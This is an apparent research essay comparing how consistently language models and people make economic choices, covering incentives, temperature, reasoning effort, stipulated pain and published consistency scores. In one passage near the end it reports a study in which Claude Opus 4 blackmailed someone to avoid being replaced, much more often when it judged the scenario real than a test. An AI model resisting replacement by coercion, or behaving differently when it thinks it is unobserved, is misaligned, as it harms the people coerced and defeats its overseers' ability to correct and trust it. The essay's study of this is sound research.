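The order effects may come partly from people's efforts to be consistent. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants in the 2015 study gave the switch version an average of 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it after a more disturbing case. Someone who has just condemned pushing a person to their death may condemn the switch too, so that their answers match, even though they would have judged it differently if they had read it first. A researcher who compares people with an AI system on moral cases should therefore vary the order for both, because a low number of contradictions may otherwise hide unstable judgments.

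Philosophers did slightly better in a later study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021), which tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five biases. Both groups were clearly biased on average across all five. The ethicists were less biased than laypeople on two, including the effect of simply describing an action as saving or as killing, and the groups did not differ significantly on the other three. Schwitzgebel pointed out that testing five biases raises the risk of a chance result. If expertise made no difference and the tests were independent, at least one of the five would be significant about 23% of the time at the usual 5% level, but two or more would be significant only about 2% of the time. The ethicists' advantage may well be real, but it is limited to certain biases.

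In research that Schwitzgebel and Cushman review, philosophers scored better than other people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have right answers. A group can therefore be more accurate than the public without being more consistent.

### Does skill carry into the laboratory?

Professionals who choose very consistently at work may not do so in an experiment. Economists have debated this using the example of football penalties. A kicker who always shoots left is perfectly consistent but easy to stop, so a skilled kicker varies direction unpredictably, choosing each side at the right rate.

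Suppose a shot to the left scores 60% of the time if the goalkeeper dives left and 95% if they dive right. A shot to the right scores 90% of the time if the goalkeeper dives left and 70% if they dive right. The kicker should shoot left at random about 36% of the time. The goalkeeper then concedes about 79% of penalties whichever way they dive, so they can't gain by guessing. Game theorists call this minimax play, because it limits how much even the best-informed opponent can gain.

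Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, asked professional footballers to play a card game with the same structure as a penalty kick. The footballers played very close to the minimax prediction, while students did not. The footballers also did well in an unfamiliar game with four options for each side, which suggested that their skill carried over to abstract problems.

Levitt, List and Reiley (2010), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, then tested students, professional bridge players, world-class poker players and American professional footballers on such games. In general, none of the four groups came close to the prediction. Levitt and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that the professionals could randomize in their own sport or card game but couldn't transfer the skill to the laboratory.

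*Does Experience Teach?* (2010), John Wooders's reanalysis of the data from the first experiment, also made the original result look weaker. It found that professionals who had chosen an option too often in the first half of play tended to choose it too seldom in the second. Their overall averages were close to the prediction partly because these deviations cancelled out. On this and some other measures, the students fitted the theory better than the professionals.

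The dispute is a good reason to distrust a baseline built by giving professionals an abstract task, although it doesn't show that skill never transfers, and the two experiments used different footballers. If fund managers score no better than students at dividing points between a blue and a red account, they may still manage funds much more consistently than students would. A baseline used to support a claim about an AI system's intended use therefore has to use a task that resembles the work.

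Guillaume Fréchette found less difference between professionals and students than either side of the football dispute might suggest. In *Laboratory Experiments: Professionals Versus Students* (2015), he reviewed just over a dozen studies that ran the same standard economic experiments on both groups. In most of them, the two groups' results led to much the same conclusion about the theory being tested, and the professionals' choices were not reliably closer to its predictions.

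A human baseline also depends on the size of any difference between experts and other people, and research on framing comes closer to measuring this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Kühberger, which found that the type of participant had no significant effect on how strongly wording influenced people. They also cite a 2014 study by Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to framing than college students.

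### Professional pay and laboratory pay

In comparisons between experts and students, the stakes often differ as well as the people. Suppose a half-hour experiment pays 10 euros. A student who earns 12 euros an hour elsewhere would make 6 euros in that time, so the experiment pays well. A surgeon who earns 200 euros an hour would make 100, so the same payment is hardly worth the effort of comparing 25 budgets carefully. If the surgeon makes more contradictory choices than the student, the reason could be a lack of interest rather than a lack of skill.

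Haigh and List tried to avoid this by paying traders 4 cents per unit and students 1 cent, after asking exchange officials what traders earned. The median trader made about $40 in roughly 25 minutes, or about $96 an hour. At the students' rate, the same bets and results would have paid $24 an hour. The median trader reported an annual income of $40,000 to $49,000, which is about $31 to $39 per hour on the floor, assuming 250 days a year at about five hours a day. Quadrupling the rate therefore raised the pay from below a typical trader's usual hourly earnings to well above them.

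So low pay is a poor explanation for the traders' large bias. But the higher rate also made each loss four times as large in dollars, and Holt and Laury found that larger real prizes can change how people handle risk. A researcher who runs only one version has to choose between matching pay to wages, which makes the experiment similarly worthwhile for both groups, and paying everyone the same amount, which keeps the possible losses identical.

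Testing both students and traders at 1 cent and at 4 cents would separate the effect of pay from the effect of expertise. If neither group behaves differently at the higher rate, then pay explains little of the gap between them. If both groups become more consistent at 4 cents, comparing students at the low rate with traders at the high rate would exaggerate the benefit of expertise. Haigh and List ran only two of these four combinations, and most studies of professionals are too small to divide by pay rate.

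Schwitzgebel and Cushman's comparison avoids this problem, because the dilemmas were hypothetical for both philosophers and other academics. For the same reason, it can't show how either group would choose with lives at stake. Professionals can also lose a client or a job over a bad decision at work, and no laboratory payment reproduces that risk. A researcher could use records of their past decisions instead, but these would be hard to interpret, as the supermarket data were, because professionals rarely face the same question twice under the same conditions.

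## Do AI systems have anything that works like stakes?

A language model has no wages or savings, and it can't lose a client over a bad decision as a stockbroker can. Nothing happens to it after it divides 100 points between two accounts. Payment affects people in three ways: it makes them try harder, gives them a reason to answer truthfully, and displaces motives such as wanting to look bold. Something other than money might have one of these effects on a model.

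Who bears the consequences also matters. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) discusses AI systems that shop on a user's behalf. If such a system books the wrong hotel room, the user pays for it. The choice has real consequences, but it isn't incentivized in the economist's sense, because the system receives nothing from it. A fund manager who invests clients' money for a fixed salary is in a similar position, except that the manager can be fired.

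Models receive what are called rewards during training. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* describes a common method in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers use the predictions to adjust the first model. These rewards change the model, but they usually end before an experiment begins, and the model's answers in the experiment normally don't change it. In Camerer and Hogarth's terms, training builds capital, while payment during an experiment buys labour.

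### Tips, threats and effort

Some users promise models tips or threaten them in the hope of getting better answers. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better when threatened. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* on five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini. They used 198 multiple-choice science problems at PhD level and 100 engineering problems, and asked each question 25 times under each of nine prompts. One prompt had no tip or threat. Others offered a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars, or threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy if the answer was wrong.

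Only five of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt showed a statistically significant difference on the science problems, and ten did on the engineering problems. Most effects were small, and they included both gains and losses. The largest gain, nearly 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash in engineering, came from a story about a mother's cancer treatment and a billion-dollar reward. An email threatening to shut the model down made two Gemini models do worse, because they sometimes responded to the email instead of the question.

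Meincke and colleagues also found large swings on individual questions, from a gain of 36 percentage points to a loss of 35. Some of these swings may be due to chance. With 25 attempts per prompt, the difference in accuracy between two identical prompts has a standard error of about 14 points on a question that the model gets right half the time. Among 198 such questions, several would show a gap of 30 points even if the prompt made no difference.

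Belotti and colleagues also found no detectable effect from promising money. Their 23 models averaged 68.6% when offered 50 cents per correct answer and 68.1% when told there was no bonus. They go too far in concluding that a model has no "effort margin", on the grounds that each question triggers a fixed computation and the model always tries as hard as its design allows. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and they can write more or less of it. But the models in this study had little room to respond to the money by reasoning for longer, because Belotti and colleagues had set the reasoning effort to high and counted any response longer than 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) as wrong.

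In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found that the wording of a prompt can change how much a model writes. They gave five older models, including GPT-4o, tasks such as coding, summarizing and creative writing. Promising $1,000 for success had mixed effects on the quality of the work. Describing the money as a possible loss led to longer answers. Telling a model that the task was meaningless, or that there was "no point in trying hard", led to shorter and worse answers from all five models.

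The models may have been following an instruction rather than slacking off as a person might when nothing is at stake. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a sentence saying that there is no point in trying hard comes close to an instruction not to try. Nahum and colleagues also used another language model to score effort and quality, and such a judge may favour longer answers. Their results are still a good reason to doubt that models always work at full capacity, but they are not evidence that a reward makes models work harder than usual.

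### Do stated stakes make choices more consistent?

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* tested this by removing the payment rule from its standard prompt. In that prompt, the researchers told each model to act as a human decision maker and maximize its payoff, which one of its 25 budget decisions, chosen at random, would determine. Without the rule, GPT-4o's average CCEI on choices about risk fell by 0.004, a statistically significant but tiny drop. The other effects were also too small for the researchers to count as substantial.

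Increasing the stated stakes had a larger effect on one model, in the opposite direction from what economists would expect.

| Stated stakes | Qwen2.5-7B, choices about risk | Qwen2.5-7B, sharing money |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| 10 times larger | 0.932 | 0.991 |
| 100 times larger | 0.899 | 0.968 |
| 1,000 times larger | 0.802 | 0.935 |

Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 doesn't change which bundles are affordable relative to one another, so a model that divided its points as before would get the same score. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, must have divided them differently. Perhaps it handles large numbers badly, in which case the result reflects its arithmetic rather than the stakes. A prompt that kept the numbers the same but changed the currency from cents to thousands of dollars would help to distinguish these explanations.

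Two of the stronger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, averaged 1.000 on the risk task with the standard prompt, so no incentive could have raised their scores. A harder task would better test whether stated stakes make stronger models more consistent.

Nahum and colleagues asked the models to rate their motivation for each task twice, which provides another check on repeatability. The two ratings had an average correlation of 0.88 without framing and 0.86 with promises, threats or discouragement. The framings raised or lowered the ratings but left them about equally repeatable. However, these were ratings rather than choices, and the models were old by 2026 standards.

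### Temperature as a substitute for stakes

Researchers can change how random a model's answers are without offering it a reward. To pick each token, the model scores every candidate and draws one at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. A setting called temperature controls how much the scores affect the draw.

When only two answers are possible, sampling with a temperature follows the logit rule, with one divided by the temperature in place of the stakes. Halving the temperature therefore has the same effect as doubling the stakes. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the answer with the higher score, apart from small differences between computers.

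A researcher can directly reduce the noise in a model's answers by lowering its temperature, whereas an economist has to pay people, which may not reduce theirs. But repeating an answer to one question is easier than giving compatible answers to 25 different ones. A model at zero temperature could still make choices that contradict each other across budgets, and it would then repeat the same contradictions every time. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* tested temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no significant effect on CCEI scores, so any contradictions in the models' choices probably came mostly from how they approached the problem rather than from random sampling.

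### Is longer reasoning the same as trying harder?

In Smith and Walker's effort model, people stop thinking when more thought is no longer worth the trouble. The closest counterpart in a language model is the amount of reasoning it writes before answering. Many developers let users set reasoning effort to low or high, and whoever pays for the tokens bears the cost. A researcher who wants more effort can therefore raise the setting instead of offering money.

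The settings do change how much models write. *HireWatch* (2026), which tests whether models comply with US employment law when a prompt puts them under pressure, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning averaged 908 characters at low effort and 2,954 at high effort. More reasoning did not consistently change the models' decisions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average result on one test fell from 51% without reasoning to 36% at low effort, but the median difference between matched cases was zero.

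Response length is also a rough measure of a model's effort, as response time is for people. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes a different measure. A model processes each token through a series of layers, and its prediction can settle early or keep changing until the last few. The paper measures the share of tokens whose predictions settle late. A long response may therefore involve little of what the paper calls deep thinking if most of its predictions settle early. When the researchers used this measure to choose among several responses, they matched or beat standard methods of combining answers while using half the computation.

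Most research on reasoning effort measures accuracy. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found diminishing returns at higher settings, especially on questions that require recalling facts. It suggests that extra reasoning can eventually introduce false alternatives. If these alternatives differ each time, the model will also become less consistent.

The best evidence on consistency comes from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens (points in a game) and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which is worth 10 on average. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 to find where each model switched. Older OpenAI models switched closer to 10 when they explained their reasoning than when they answered directly, which suggests that reasoning helped them calculate the average. A model that does this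 calculation every time will also give the same answer however the researcher phrases the question.

In later tests, the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly varied between repeated runs, with standard deviations below 0.04 points. Claude Opus 5's varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.31. None of these models had anything at stake, yet they showed the near-perfect repeatability an economist would hope to get from a very well-paid participant.

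But reasoning helps only if it leads to the same rule each time. When Mikaelson and colleagues described a disaster, such as a bridge closing, that would follow a low outcome, rewording the scenario hardly changed the models' answers. Small changes in wording shifted the switching point by 15% to 24% of the scale when a scenario left it unclear whether to maximize a quantity or show restraint. The researchers suggest that the models resolved this ambiguity anew each time. More reasoning wouldn't necessarily help there, since it could lead to a different conclusion on every attempt. Researchers could test the effect of reasoning directly by asking a model the same budget questions at several effort settings and comparing the contradictions in its answers.

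### Truthful answers and the wish to please

Payment rules can give people a reason to report what they really want. It isn't clear that a model has a hidden selling price to misreport, but stated rewards can affect whether it gives an answer without evidence. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) had models label facts about people, such as their occupation, from texts that sometimes didn't contain the answer. In those cases the right response was that the information was missing. Models gave an unsupported occupation 17.0% of the time with no incentive and 29.3% when the prompt promised money for giving an answer.

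Threatening to remove the model for low accuracy also raised the rate, to 25.7%, even though the threat was meant to encourage care. On questions about gender, GPT-5.6 Luna declined to answer in 49.8% of cases with the threat, down from 67.7% without it. A reminder that different people can share a name reduced the unsupported occupations to zero.

These effects are much larger than those of tips and threats on exam questions, probably because a model offered money can easily stop saying "I don't know" but can't produce knowledge it lacks. Promising money for any answer is also a badly designed incentive, which would tempt people to guess too. Cox and Sadiraj warn that higher stakes give people more reason to be untruthful under a bad payment rule, and this seems to apply to stated stakes as well.

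Payment's third function, displacing other motives, is harder to reproduce in a model. People who want to look generous may stop acting generously when it costs them money. A model's tendency to please the user comes from training, and a promised tip is further evidence of what would please the user. The tip therefore probably works through that tendency instead of competing with it. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* warns that heavy training on human ratings can lead models to tailor answers to what the prompt seems to expect, and compares this to participants who try to please the experimenter.

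*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found that emotional appeals barely changed models' accuracy. Encouraging sentences written by people changed it by 2.2%, and insecure ones had no effect. The paper suggests that some of the losses in accuracy came from a tendency to please a frustrated user. On this evidence, a neutral prompt is a safer way to limit this tendency than adding a reward.

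### Stipulated pain and pleasure

Money may be the wrong reward to describe. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, described pain and pleasure instead. They told nine models to get as many points as possible in a game by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. In one version, choosing 3 would also cause momentary pain. In another, choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The researchers varied the intensity with numbers from 1 to 10 or with words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" (for pain) or "exhilarating" (for pleasure), and ran each prompt 50 times.

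When no pain or pleasure was involved, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs. Four models switched away from 3 in most of their answers once the pain or pleasure was strong enough, which the researchers called a trade-off.

| Model | Pain in numbers | Pain in words | Pleasure in numbers | Pleasure in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Command R+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
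| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | No | No | No | Yes |

Even Cohere's Command R+ went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain however mild. Claude 3 Opus often refused to play when the pain or pleasure was extreme, in one case because it would not engage with self-harm "even hypothetically".

Keeling and colleagues think training explains much of this. Models trained to avoid harm may reject any option that mentions pain, and models trained to be helpful may pursue points, the user's stated goal, and ignore pleasure. They stress that the results don't show whether a model feels anything. A model could represent how strongly pain motivates people and use that to choose as a person would, without being motivated itself.

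A model's consistency depends on how sharply it switches. Keeling and colleagues fitted curves of the same form as the logit rule. On these curves, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose 3 about 6% of the time when the pain is one step above its switching point on the numerical scale, and GPT-4o would do so about 17% of the time. If we count only whether a model chooses 3, Claude would make the same choice in about 89% of pairs of attempts at that level, and GPT-4o in about 72%.

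Adding pain moves the model along these curves without making them steeper. Every model always chose 3 when there was no pain, so enough pain to bring a model near its switching point makes its answers less repeatable. Economists use "higher stakes" to mean multiplying the value of every option, which widens the gap between the options. Stipulated pain makes only one option worse, which can turn an easy choice into a close one.

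A few choices were contradictory in a stronger sense. When choosing 3 meant "excruciating" pain, Claude 3 Opus chose 1 in 46 of 50 runs, although 2 was also painless and offered more points. Keeling and colleagues suggest extreme caution as a possible reason. Llama 3.1-8b, a small model from Meta, also often chose 1, and may not have followed the more complicated game.

Later work raises doubts about whether models are responding to more than the wording. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) repeated the game with Google's small gemma-2-9b-it model. The model almost always avoided pain. It often chose pleasure when the prompt described it with a number, but mostly ignored it when the prompt used words. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) extended the experiment to rewards and penalties described without the words "pain" and "pleasure", because models might be relying on everyday associations with those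 words or merely comparing intensities.

### Computing power, steering and dollars

Mikaelson and colleagues extended this research to 2026 models and varied who would be affected. After running the token game with no consequences, they told nine models that the final number of tokens would affect the model itself, another AI system or a human. For the model or another AI system, the tokens would determine either extra computing power or how strongly its future behaviour would be steered towards being helpful. For a human, they would determine an amount of money, at $10 per token.

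Eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these consequences, and GPT-5.6 Sol responded to none. Of 42 valid comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards the safer option. Claude Opus 5 became more cautious when the tokens affected itself or another AI system, but not when they meant money for a person, where it was already very cautious. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not respond to the consequences for AI systems, but became more cautious when the tokens meant money for a person.

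Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also more cautious when the imaginary sums were larger. Instead of a gamble worth $10 on average, they would accept a sure amount about 5% lower. When the gamble was worth $10 million, they would accept about 15% less. Holt and Laury saw a similar increase in caution among people, but only when the larger prizes were real. The models seem to treat hypothetical money somewhat as people treat real money, perhaps because they learned from text about real decisions, or because developers trained them to be careful when a lot is at stake.

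These are changes in preference, not consistency. The study gives only one hint about consistency under stated consequences. When its tokens affected steering, the small model Qwen3-8B no longer moved steadily towards the sure amount as that amount rose, so the researchers couldn't calculate a valid switching point. Like the CCEI results for Qwen2.5-7B, this suggests that a more complicated or dramatic prompt can make a small model's choices less orderly, not that stakes make a model more careful.

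### Choices that take effect

A stated consequence is still only text, but researchers can get closer to real stakes by having the model do what it chose. Nahum and colleagues offered models 1,500 pairs of tasks and told them to choose one from each pair and carry it out. Models tended to choose the task for which they had reported more motivation in a separate conversation. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher than the other on average, on a 100-point scale. When it switched, the two ratings did not differ significantly. This fits the logit rule, under which people also switch most often between options they value about equally.

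These models' stated preferences therefore matched their choices, at least roughly. But the researchers stopped each response before the model began the task, so the choice didn't count, although the model had been told it would. A stronger test would be to have the model complete the dull task it had picked and then see whether it picked that task again. Even then, the model would be doing real work, but the work would not necessarily be unpleasant for it.

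Some developers have given models choices that take effect. In its 2025 welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it could. Anthropic later let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end some conversations with persistently abusive users in its chat app. Because the model's choice really does end the conversation, it comes closer to an incentivized choice than one made for a promised tip. But a tendency to leave abusive conversations doesn't show how often the model would make the same decision if the same conversation were repeated. The tendency may also reflect training to avoid harmful requests, as Keeling and colleagues suspect of pain avoidance.

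### When a model treats the scenario as a test

People who doubt that an experimenter will pay them may answer as if the choice were hypothetical. For this reason, the principles of human experiments that *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* reviews include avoiding deception. Researchers who work with models routinely break this principle. For example, no one who offered a model a trillion-dollar tip was going to pay it, and models have plenty of text to learn that from. The failure of tips to improve answers may therefore mean that money doesn't matter to models, or only that the promise wasn't believable.

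Some models behave differently when they judge that a situation is real. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, tested whether models would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1% of cases when it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers didn't assign these judgments at random, so the details that made a scenario seem real may also have made blackmail more likely. Even so, the gap is much larger than most effects of promised rewards.

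It is harder to say what this means for budget choices, because a list of 25 investment problems looks like a test whatever stakes the prompt describes. Mikaelson and colleagues say they can't tell whether their models treated the stakes as real. They also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own. A researcher could test this by putting the same budget decisions into an ordinary-looking request, such as dividing a shopping budget for a user, and comparing the model's contradictions in the two settings.

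### Two readings of "no stakes"

One reading is that AI answers are hypothetical choices. The model gets nothing for its answers, even when promised a tip, so they should be grouped with those of a person paid a flat fee. This reading correctly describes what happens after the answer, and it has the advantage of not requiring a theory of what a model wants.

The other reading is that the contrast between paid and unpaid choices doesn't apply to models. We call a person's answer hypothetical because the same person could be paid for it and might then try harder. An unpaid person may be saving effort for later, but there is little sign that a model holds effort back until someone offers money. On this view, a model's answers are unpaid in the same sense as a calculator's, which is no reason to expect money to improve them.

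The evidence on effort favours the second reading. Promised money hardly changes accuracy, removing the payment rule lowered GPT-4o's CCEI score by 0.004, and several 2026 models repeat themselves almost perfectly in a game with no consequences. But stating stakes did make models more cautious and less willing to admit ignorance, and it made one small model much less consistent. Stated stakes seem to affect models as part of the question, like its wording. Prompts with and without a payment rule are different tasks for a model, and a consistency score from either should come with the exact text.

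The two readings could lead to different predictions about systems that keep resources from one task to the next. Suppose an AI agent had a computing budget for its own future work, and its investment choices could increase or reduce that budget. Researchers could randomly select which choices actually changed it. If the agent contradicted itself less often on those choices, it would make sense to describe its other answers as hypothetical.

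## What published comparisons of AI and human consistency compared

The best-known claim that an AI system chooses more consistently than people comes from comparing a model that had nothing at stake with people who had very little. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave the same budget problems to GPT-3.5-Turbo and to people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. OpenAI has replaced that model many times since, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. The human side of the experiment still matters because a later study of newer models reused it.

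In every problem, the chooser divided 100 points between two things. In the risk problems, these were two assets, each with an even chance of being the only one to pay out. In the other three kinds of problem, they were money today and money in a month, money for the chooser and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. GPT-3.5 answered 25 problems of one kind in each run, and the researchers did 100 runs for each kind.

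| Type of choice | GPT-3.5, average CCEI | People, average CCEI | GPT-3.5 runs without violations | People without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.980 | 95% | 61% |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.985 | 89% | 79% |
| Sharing | 0.997 | 0.967 | 81% | 52% |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.963 | 92% | 43% |

The researchers split the 347 participants at random among three versions of the problems, so the human scores in the table come from only about 115 people. GPT-3.5's lead looks slight in the CCEI and large in the share without violations, because most of the people's contradictions were small.

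Average scores in the earlier human studies ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, a span five times GPT-3.5's largest lead over the Prolific sample. GPT-3.5 scored above all of these averages, so replacing the Prolific sample with one from those studies would have changed only the size of its lead, which could have been anywhere from less than 0.01 to almost 0.19.

Part of the range in scores comes from the budgets. Random choosers would average about 0.72 on the Prolific sample's problems, compared with 0.659 on the ones that Choi and colleagues gave their Dutch panel. The Prolific sample scored 0.10 higher than the Dutch panel on risk, but the difference falls to 0.04 after subtracting the random choosers' average on each set of budgets.

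### What the people had at stake

Each participant received $6 for finishing, or about $12 an hour at the median time of 30.5 minutes. The researchers also picked one participant in 30 for a bonus, which depended on one randomly drawn decision out of that person's 100. Any single decision therefore had a 1 in 3,000 chance of determining a bonus.

Suppose a careless answer wasted 5% of a $50 allocation. The participant would lose $2.50 if that decision counted, but the average loss is $2.50 / 3,000, or less than a tenth of a cent. A participant earns that much in a quarter of a second at $12 an hour. In the Dutch experiment, wasting 5% of a round worth 25 euros cost 5 euro cents on average, about 60 times as much.

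Economists who favour random payment might object that participants should treat each decision as the one that counts, because their answer matters only if it is. This is a good reason to expect honest answers, but a weaker reason to expect careful ones. Extra thought earns almost nothing on average, so Smith and Walker's effort model predicts little of it.

Yet these people chose very consistently, so the bonus is unlikely to have made them careful. Some may have enjoyed the problems or felt they owed the researchers half an hour of honest effort. The instructions also warned that anyone who got the comprehension questions wrong might not be able to continue, which may have kept some careless people out of the sample.

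Higher pay would probably have narrowed the gap without reversing it. Even people who never contradicted themselves would have beaten GPT-3.5 by only 0.001 to 0.003. To match the model on risk, higher pay would have had to cut the share of people with violations from 39% to 5%, a far larger effect than pay had in the pooled studies of preference reversals.

### Why the food score doesn't isolate the effect of pay

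People's food choices could not affect their bonus. The instructions described these choices as hypothetical, and people would receive a fixed $50 if one of them was selected for payment. People also scored lowest on food, but having no money at stake does not necessarily explain the difference between 0.963 for food and 0.980 for risk.

The other scores are evidence against this. People's choices about sharing could affect their bonus, but the average score for these choices was 0.967, nearly as low as for food. Average scores for the three kinds of choice that could pay out differed by up to 0.018, so the type of problem affects scores whether or not money is at stake.

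What people want also affects how easily they contradict themselves. In the time problems, people put nearly all their points wherever the return was higher. Following that rule only requires comparing two numbers and never violates GARP, whereas someone who wants both meat and tomatoes has to find a new balance each time the prices change. The food quantities were also strange, since 100 points could buy as much as 100 kilograms of meat.

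The same people made all four kinds of choice, in random order, so differences between people and tiredness probably don't explain the low food score. But pay and subject matter changed together. To separate their effects, a researcher could give everyone the food problems and promise a random half of the participants the food they choose and the other half a fixed $50.

### The same budgets in different words

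The other two versions of the problems kept the budgets but changed how the prompt presented them. In the standard wording, each point in an asset returned, for example, 0.8 dollars. The second version described the same price as 1.25 points per dollar. The third replaced the free division of points with a list of 11 options.

| Type of choice | Standard wording | Points per dollar | List of 11 options |
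|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

These are GPT-3.5's scores. People's scores also fell, significantly for risk and time, but Chen and colleagues found that the model's fell further. All eight of its lower scores are below 0.918, the average of the earlier human studies, and its score of 0.698 for sharing is no better than random choice. GPT-3.5 was therefore nearly perfectly consistent only when the problem was written in one particular way.

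The model seemed to understand the new wording. When asked, it correctly calculated that 90 points would return $72 at 1.25 points per dollar. The researchers suggest that it fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split". That can't be the whole explanation, because a chooser who always splits the points equally never violates GARP.

Another possibility is that GPT-3.5 favored larger numbers. In the standard wording, a larger number means a better deal, but in points per dollar it means a worse one. This habit would make its choices look sensible with the standard wording and contradictory with points per dollar. The results from the sharing problems fit this explanation. With the standard wording, GPT-3.5 almost always bought less of whatever became more expensive (a correlation of −0.95 between relative price and relative quantity). With points per dollar, it tended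 to buy more (0.27).

Stronger models seem less sensitive to how problems are presented. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* replaced free division with a list of 21 options, which made the small models Llama and Qwen less consistent, but not GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. Putting all 25 problems into one prompt, instead of asking them one at a time, also lowered only the small models' scores.

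Andrews proposes giving a model several wordings of the same formal problem and counting contradictions between its answers as violations. Chen and colleagues scored each wording separately, so their figures leave out contradictions between wordings. They couldn't have counted such contradictions for people, because each person saw only one wording.

### A hundred runs and a hundred people

The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to act as "a human decision maker" and choose what it liked most. They then compared 100 runs with about 115 people, treating each run as a separate participant. But they set the temperature to zero, so the runs differed mainly in the prices they contained.

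A check in the paper's appendix shows how little the runs differed. The researchers created artificial choosers by randomly drawing 25 decisions from different runs or different people, as in the method that Andreoni and colleagues prefer. The table compares how often these artificial choosers violated GARP with how often single runs and single people did.

| Type of choice | Single GPT-3.5 runs | Mixed GPT-3.5 runs | Single people | Mixed people |
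|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 5% | 8% | 39% | 95% |
| Time | 11% | 26% | 21% | 97% |
| Sharing | 19% | 26% | 48% | 99.8% |
| Food | 8% | 8.5% | 57% | 99.8% |

A set of choices mixed from different people almost always contradicts itself, because people want different things. In three of the four kinds of choice, a set mixed from different GPT-3.5 runs contradicted itself only a little more often than a single run did, so the runs were more like one person taking the test 100 times than like 100 people.

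With 100 runs, a researcher can estimate precisely how GPT-3.5 scores with this prompt, but learns nothing about other models. The four models in the 2025 study averaged between 0.953 and 1.000 on risk. That range is more than twice as wide as GPT-3.5's lead over people, so a claim about AI systems in general requires testing a sample of models, not just running one model many times.

It is also hard to make one model's answers vary as a group of people's would. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to choose as a young child, an elderly person or someone with a college education, among others, and its consistency scores hardly changed. In the 2025 study, 14 such roles made no significant difference to the consistency of any of the four models. A higher temperature made GPT-3.5's preferences vary more from run to run but left its average consistency about the same.

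Andrews recommends keeping a model in one role throughout each set of problems, because there is no obvious reason to expect choices made in different roles to agree. Human consistency should likewise be measured within each participant, since nobody expects one participant's choices to be consistent with another's.

Reusens and colleagues describe the same uniformity as a concern for markets, where many shoppers might rely on a few similar models. They add that updating a model can substantially change which products it favours. In a study, that would be like every participant changing their mind on the same day. A consistency score therefore applies only to the version of the model tested, even if the researcher ran it thousands of times.

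### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 study gave the same kind of budget problems to four newer models, though all four are old by late-2026 standards. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) covers more recent models. It tested twelve models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, against the axioms of choice theory instead of a human score.

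| Study | Models | Task | People | Pay for people | Exclusions | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 25 budgets of each of four kinds | About 115 US adults on Prolific | $6 and a 1 in 30 chance of a bonus | Model's refusals; people faced comprehension checks | New, July 2023 |
| *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 25 budgets each for risk and sharing | The same Prolific sample, plus averages from older studies | As above for the Prolific sample | Invalid answers, replaced until each run had 25 valid ones | Old |
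| Buchanan and Foster | Twelve models | One asset from a short menu | None | None | Answers outside the menu lower the model's score | None |

None of these studies compares a 2026 model with people. To claim that the latest systems choose more consistently than people, one would have to combine results from different tasks or assume that newer models are at least as consistent as older ones.

Buchanan and Foster described each asset by its average return and its risk, and required the model to answer with a single token. They could read the internal scores behind that token for models with published weights, which is impossible with people. The models almost never ranked assets in a circle, and rejected assets that were worse in every respect. But changing an option's place in the menu or adding a third asset that nobody should want could change how strongly a model favoured an option.

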